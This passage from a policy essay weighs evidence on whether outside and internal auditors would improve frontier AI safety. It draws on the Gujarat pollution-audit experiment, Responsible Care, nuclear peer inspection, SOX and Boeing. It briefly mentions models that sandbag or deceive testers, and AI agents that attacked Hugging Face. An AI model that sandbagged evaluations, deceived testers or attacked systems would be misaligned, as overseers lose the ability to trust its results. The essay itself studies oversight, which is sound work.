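No internal audit function appears in the third column. Outside assessors appear twice, but neither Apollo nor METR demonstrably changed a release. This is limited evidence about whether auditors are useful, because no developer in these cases is known to have had a dedicated audit team checking its models before release, and outside assessors have often arrived late, looked at one narrow question or had no power over the decision. The cases are better evidence of whether companies can act on bad news from their own staff than of what an independent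 auditor would achieve.

### Warnings that stay private

Companies like to publicise restraint but have little reason to announce that they overruled a warning, so outsiders will probably never hear of it unless something visibly goes wrong. The public learned of the doubts over GPT-4o because OpenAI had to withdraw the update and explain itself, and of the June 2026 security alert because agents went on to attack Hugging Face.

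Uneven disclosure can greatly distort the evidence. Suppose, as an invented example, that companies receive 40 serious warnings, act on 10 and overrule 30. If 8 of the decisions to act are announced and only 3 of the overruled warnings become public, a reader would see companies acting on 8 of 11 warnings, or 73%, when the true figure is 25%. Nobody knows the real numbers, but any count of the rows in the table has the same problem.

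Longer reports do not solve the problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) conceded that even with hundreds of pages of system cards and risk reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) quotes this passage in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* as an admission that a report's length does not show how complete it is. thezvi worries that any company could game a required risk report if it wanted to, and that tests and audits may have no real power over a release.

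The public cases could also have the opposite bias and understate how much checks influence the way companies design their models. Engineers who know that testers will look for deception may train it out of a model months before launch, so the model passes. A manager may drop a risky product early because she expects the safety team to object. Neither case would produce a delay or an announcement.

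Measuring either bias would require a complete list of warnings, including those that managers rejected. An internal auditor could build one from test reports, security alerts and release minutes, then compare each warning with the release plan on the day the warning arrived and with what the company released. Companies could help by giving an embedded evaluator the planned launch date of each model before testing starts. The evaluator could keep the date confidential until after the launch, then publish it with any serious objections and what the company did about them.

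## What experiments and experience in other industries show

Nobody has compared AI companies that have auditors with otherwise similar companies that do not. Researchers have made such comparisons in other industries, including one experiment. How far their results apply to AI depends mostly on whether anyone can check the auditor's conclusions.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered heavily polluting factories to have yearly environmental audits. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the state regulator. The safeguards looked strict, since auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit a factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports.

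Even so, regulators, auditors and factories all considered the reports unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. It covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked about half of the plants at random and changed four things for them:

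- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

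Near the end of the second year, the engineers also checked a sample of plants under the old system, and the auditors of those plants did not expect the checks.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the repeat checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system thus cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining the scheme.

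About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. For one common measure of water pollution, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the estimated reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The share of readings within the limit did not rise significantly, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to face severe penalties. The regulator ordered or threatened closure, or cut off utilities, in more than 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

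Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this pay had a separate effect, but something else could have changed at the same time. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without checks, auditors could pocket a higher fee without doing more work. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with checks.

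AI developers also choose who assesses them, and even an unpaid evaluator needs the developer to invite it back. The Gujarat results support taking that choice away from the company, provided someone also checks the evaluator's work. Random assignment would be harder in AI, where few organisations can do these assessments, than in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment.

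Repeat checks are even harder to apply to AI. Two honest teams testing a model for sandbagging may reach different conclusions, whereas two engineers can sample the same chimney with the same kind of instrument. If the teams' pay depended on agreement, they might learn to use the same methods and make the same mistakes. Repeat checks would suit claims that can be compared with a clear record, such as which checkpoint the testers used or whether the logs match the published score.

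For harder questions, a regulator could test the evaluators. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal to change something secretly and see whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could do this in AI using models with planted flaws, although an evaluator who finds planted flaws may still miss natural ones.

The factories' response would be the hardest part to reproduce with AI companies. Gujarat's regulator had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment, whereas AI companies that break the White House Accord face no set penalty. With more honest audits, the public might therefore learn more about AI companies without the companies changing their behavior.

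### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry tried self-regulation with much weaker checks. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies generally. Their US trade association created the Responsible Care programme in 1989 and made it compulsory for its members, who later numbered about 180.

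Members agreed to follow more than 100 management practices but set their own targets. A company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox studied the programme for *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

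King and Lenox found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies. Their comparison covered 1,500 companies and adjusted for differences in plant size and products, as Lenox explained in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). But companies chose whether to join, and those that struggled to reduce pollution may have joined to get help or improve their image. A second analysis that addressed this problem found no significant effect of membership, but it relied on the few plants whose membership had changed.

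Companies choose whether to join the programme, and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* deals with this by looking at each company's other plants. If local pressure over a plant in New Jersey leads a company to join, that pressure should not directly affect the company's plant in Louisiana, so the programme is a more likely cause of any change in pollution there. This reasoning fails if the company applies technology from one plant at the other, a possibility the paper tests for.

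Across 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, they found no reduction in pollution relative to output that they could attribute to membership. They estimated output from the number of employees. In some calculations, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution was 7–9% higher than it would have been outside the programme. The industry average was falling by 6% a year, so this difference equals about one year's progress.

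From 2005, the programme required certification by outside auditors. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. An earlier draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) had reported a decline in emissions, so the result seems to depend on the method. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, but they give little reason to expect a large one.

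The trade association, the American Chemistry Council, now presents these audits as a strength. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo them and that members' hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6% since 2017. Without figures for companies outside the programme, a reader cannot tell whether the programme contributed to the fall.

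Outside checks may have worked in Gujarat but failed in Responsible Care because they examined different things. Responsible Care's certifiers looked mainly at management systems, while Gujarat's auditors measured pollution and other engineers repeated the measurements. If this explains the difference, compliance audits like those Illinois will require may also fail, especially since AI developers write their own safety frameworks, much as chemical companies set their own targets.

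Researchers could judge Responsible Care only because American law makes many plants report their releases of toxic chemicals, whether or not they belong to the programme. AI has no comparable measure. A count of safety incidents would be a poor substitute, because a company with better monitoring would find more incidents and look worse.

### How nuclear operators inspect one another

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other operators' plants, visit each plant roughly every two years. They spend about two weeks watching people work and rate the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The ratings are confidential, but chief executives see how their plants compare with others. The industry's mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums,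 and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a plant to close.

The safety record of American plants improved greatly in the following decades, but the Commission also tightened its rules after the accident, and operators gained experience. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries almost every company tends to join such a programme at the same time, which leaves researchers with no non-members to compare them with. So nobody can say with much confidence how much of the improvement INPO caused, or which part of its system mattered most.

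Peer pressure alone probably does not explain INPO's reputation for success, because the chemical industry's association also relied on it in Responsible Care, a roughly comparable program. The association brought companies together at thousands of meetings a year and considered embarrassment in front of other executives its most effective tool. Outside inspection may not be enough either, given the results of certification in the chemical industry, although INPO's inspectors watch operators at work and chemical certifiers mostly did not. Insurance gives operators a financial reason to improve, but a higher premium costs them far less than having a reactor shut down.

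The regulator is the most plausible reason a bad rating was so hard to ignore. According to King and Lenox, INPO twice gave its assessment to the Commission, which then carried out an inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. Peers could find problems that a government inspector might miss, and the government could act if the operator did not. This inference rests on two industries that differ in many other ways, so it deserves less weight than the Gujarat experiment.

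AI developers share one of the nuclear operators' motives, since a disaster at one company could bring restrictions on all of them. But most American power companies at the time served separate territories and had little to gain commercially from seeing another's control room. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's training systems, by contrast, could learn how to build a better competing product. Peer inspectors might therefore have to limit themselves to subjects such as access controls, monitoring and incident response. This would still go further than the 2025 exercise in which the two companies tested each other's models but not each other's operations.

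Other industries' use of insurance would be hard to copy for AI at present. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers exclude harm from AI because the risks are new and potentially catastrophic. They hope audits will supply the information insurers need to set premiums. That information may take a long time to arrive, because even an audit that describes a company's safeguards well can leave the chance of a catastrophe very uncertain.

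### Internal auditors and company accounts

Finance should offer the best evidence on internal audit teams, because companies have employed them for decades. Prawitt, Smith and Wood (2009), in *Internal Audit Quality and Earnings Management*, rated the teams of listed companies on criteria such as experience, training and whether they reported to the board's audit committee. Companies with better teams showed fewer signs of manipulating their earnings, such as beating analysts' forecasts by a suspiciously small margin.

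This is encouraging, but as with the research Schuett cites, the explanation may be that well-run companies hire better auditors. Counts of known errors can mislead in the other direction. Suppose two companies each make ten accounting errors, and a strong audit team at one finds eight while a weak team at the other finds two. The company with the strong team would look worse because it would have four times as many known errors.

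*The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) made a better comparison. After the fraud at the energy company Enron, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 required managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting and outside auditors to check those controls. Companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands could delay compliance. Companies just above and just below that threshold were otherwise similar, so differences between them probably came from the rule. Those that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously. They also faced substantial costs, and on balance the rule reduced the market value of small companies. However, Iliev measured the effect of a legal requirement, not of having an internal audit team.

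Companies also often fail to disclose weak controls. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, examined companies that later corrected their accounts because of control failures. Only a minority had disclosed the weakness while the accounts were wrong, even though they had a legal duty to report on their controls. An AI developer's voluntary statement that its safeguards work should therefore carry limited weight unless someone has tested them.

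Griffin and Tang, cited by Duflo and colleagues, studied a credit rating agency where a business-oriented team rated complex securities and a surveillance team monitored them. The surveillance team's judgements were more accurate, and the size of the disagreement between the teams predicted later downgrades. This supports separating an AI company's checkers from the people who want to launch the product. Separation has limits, though, because the surveillance team's better judgement did not by itself protect investors who relied on the published rating.

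Outside auditors can lose their independence too. Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues, and some of the consulting left the firm auditing work it had helped design. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act restricted such arrangements and created a body to inspect accounting firms. That body's inspectors have repeatedly complained that auditors tick boxes and overlook details.

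Brundage and colleagues compare an AI developer's system card to financial statements and its safety measures to financial controls. The comparison works well for controls, because an auditor can test who has access to model weights much as she tests who can approve a payment.

A later correction is weaker evidence of poor work in a system card than in financial accounts. Accounting standards define when a company may count a sale as revenue, so a later correction can establish that the original figure was wrong. No settled standard defines how hard testers must try before they report that a model lacks an ability. If someone later draws out that ability with a new technique, the testers may have been careless or may have done everything reasonable at the time.

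### Boeing's checkers and the 737 MAX

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had authorised certain Boeing employees to certify work on its behalf, but Boeing paid them and managed their careers.

In internal Boeing surveys cited by Brundage and colleagues, 39% of respondents felt undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported a safety concern. Managers often overruled technical experts to keep to the company's schedule.

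Brundage and colleagues also repeat a figure of 96% for the share of the aircraft's parts that Boeing certified itself. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused one piece of flight-control software to push the nose down, so who examined that software, and how thoroughly, mattered more than the overall share.

Boeing's representatives approved technical work themselves, unlike internal auditors. An internal auditor could have told Boeing's directors about the survey results, but Boeing would also have paid her salary. At AI companies too, a formal duty to someone outside management offers little protection if managers still control the checker's pay and promotion. In 2020 Congress limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened protection for whistleblowers.

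Brundage and colleagues conclude that AI auditors should be independent third parties. The crashes support that view by showing how checkers employed by the company can fail, but one disaster can't establish how often they do. Regulators had delegated work to manufacturers for decades, and commercial aviation has an exceptional safety record overall.

The FAA relied on Boeing partly because the company had more of the necessary experts. Governments would have at least as much trouble hiring people who understand frontier models, which is why Brundage and colleagues want private auditors under public supervision. But private auditors also compete with AI companies for staff. If they cannot hire enough specialists, they will have to rely on the audited company's engineers to explain the evidence, and could approve conclusions they do not fully understand.

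### What AI auditors could borrow

*Frontier AI Auditing* also draws on industries where checks are more routine, such as dairy. Farmers test milk first, processing plants test it when it arrives, and government inspectors take random samples along the way. Contamination that escapes one test may show up in another, because the testers use different methods and have different incentives. The same reasoning supports having several kinds of AI assessor.

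Penetration testing is a closer match for testing AI safeguards. A company hires skilled attackers to try to break into its systems within agreed limits, then fixes what they find before inviting them back. These testers combine small weaknesses that would appear as separate items on a checklist. Brundage and colleagues want AI audits to include this kind of creative attack. They also warn that a failure to break in is weak evidence of safety, because a determined government could bring more skill and money than the testers did.

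They also propose a body, modelled on the one that inspects accounting firms, that would inspect AI auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Of their recommendations, this is the closest to the repeat checks in Gujarat. The record in accounting suggests that the inspectors should redo a sample of the auditors' tests themselves.

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having the audited company pay its auditor: insurers or large customers could pay, a regulator could run a common fund, or the industry could contribute through a levy. They recommend none of these yet because there is little evidence about which works best. Their caution is justified, because even the Gujarat experiment did not test central payment on its own.

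AI companies could help produce better evidence by taking part in an experiment. The six that signed the White House Accord are too few to divide into two groups, but the experiment could compare individual claims instead. If each company released three major models a year and made ten checkable claims about each, such as the date of a test or the failure rate of a classifier, there would be 180 claims a year. An independent body could choose half of the claims at random and tell the companies in advance that those were likely to be rechecked. It would later check a sample from both halves and compare how many were false.

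Claims from the same company would tend to be right or wrong together, so the results would be less certain than those from 180 independent claims. Companies might also take more care over every claim once the experiment began, which would hide part of the effect. Finally, the experiment would measure only whether companies report more accurately, whereas the researchers in Gujarat could go back to the factories and measure the pollution.
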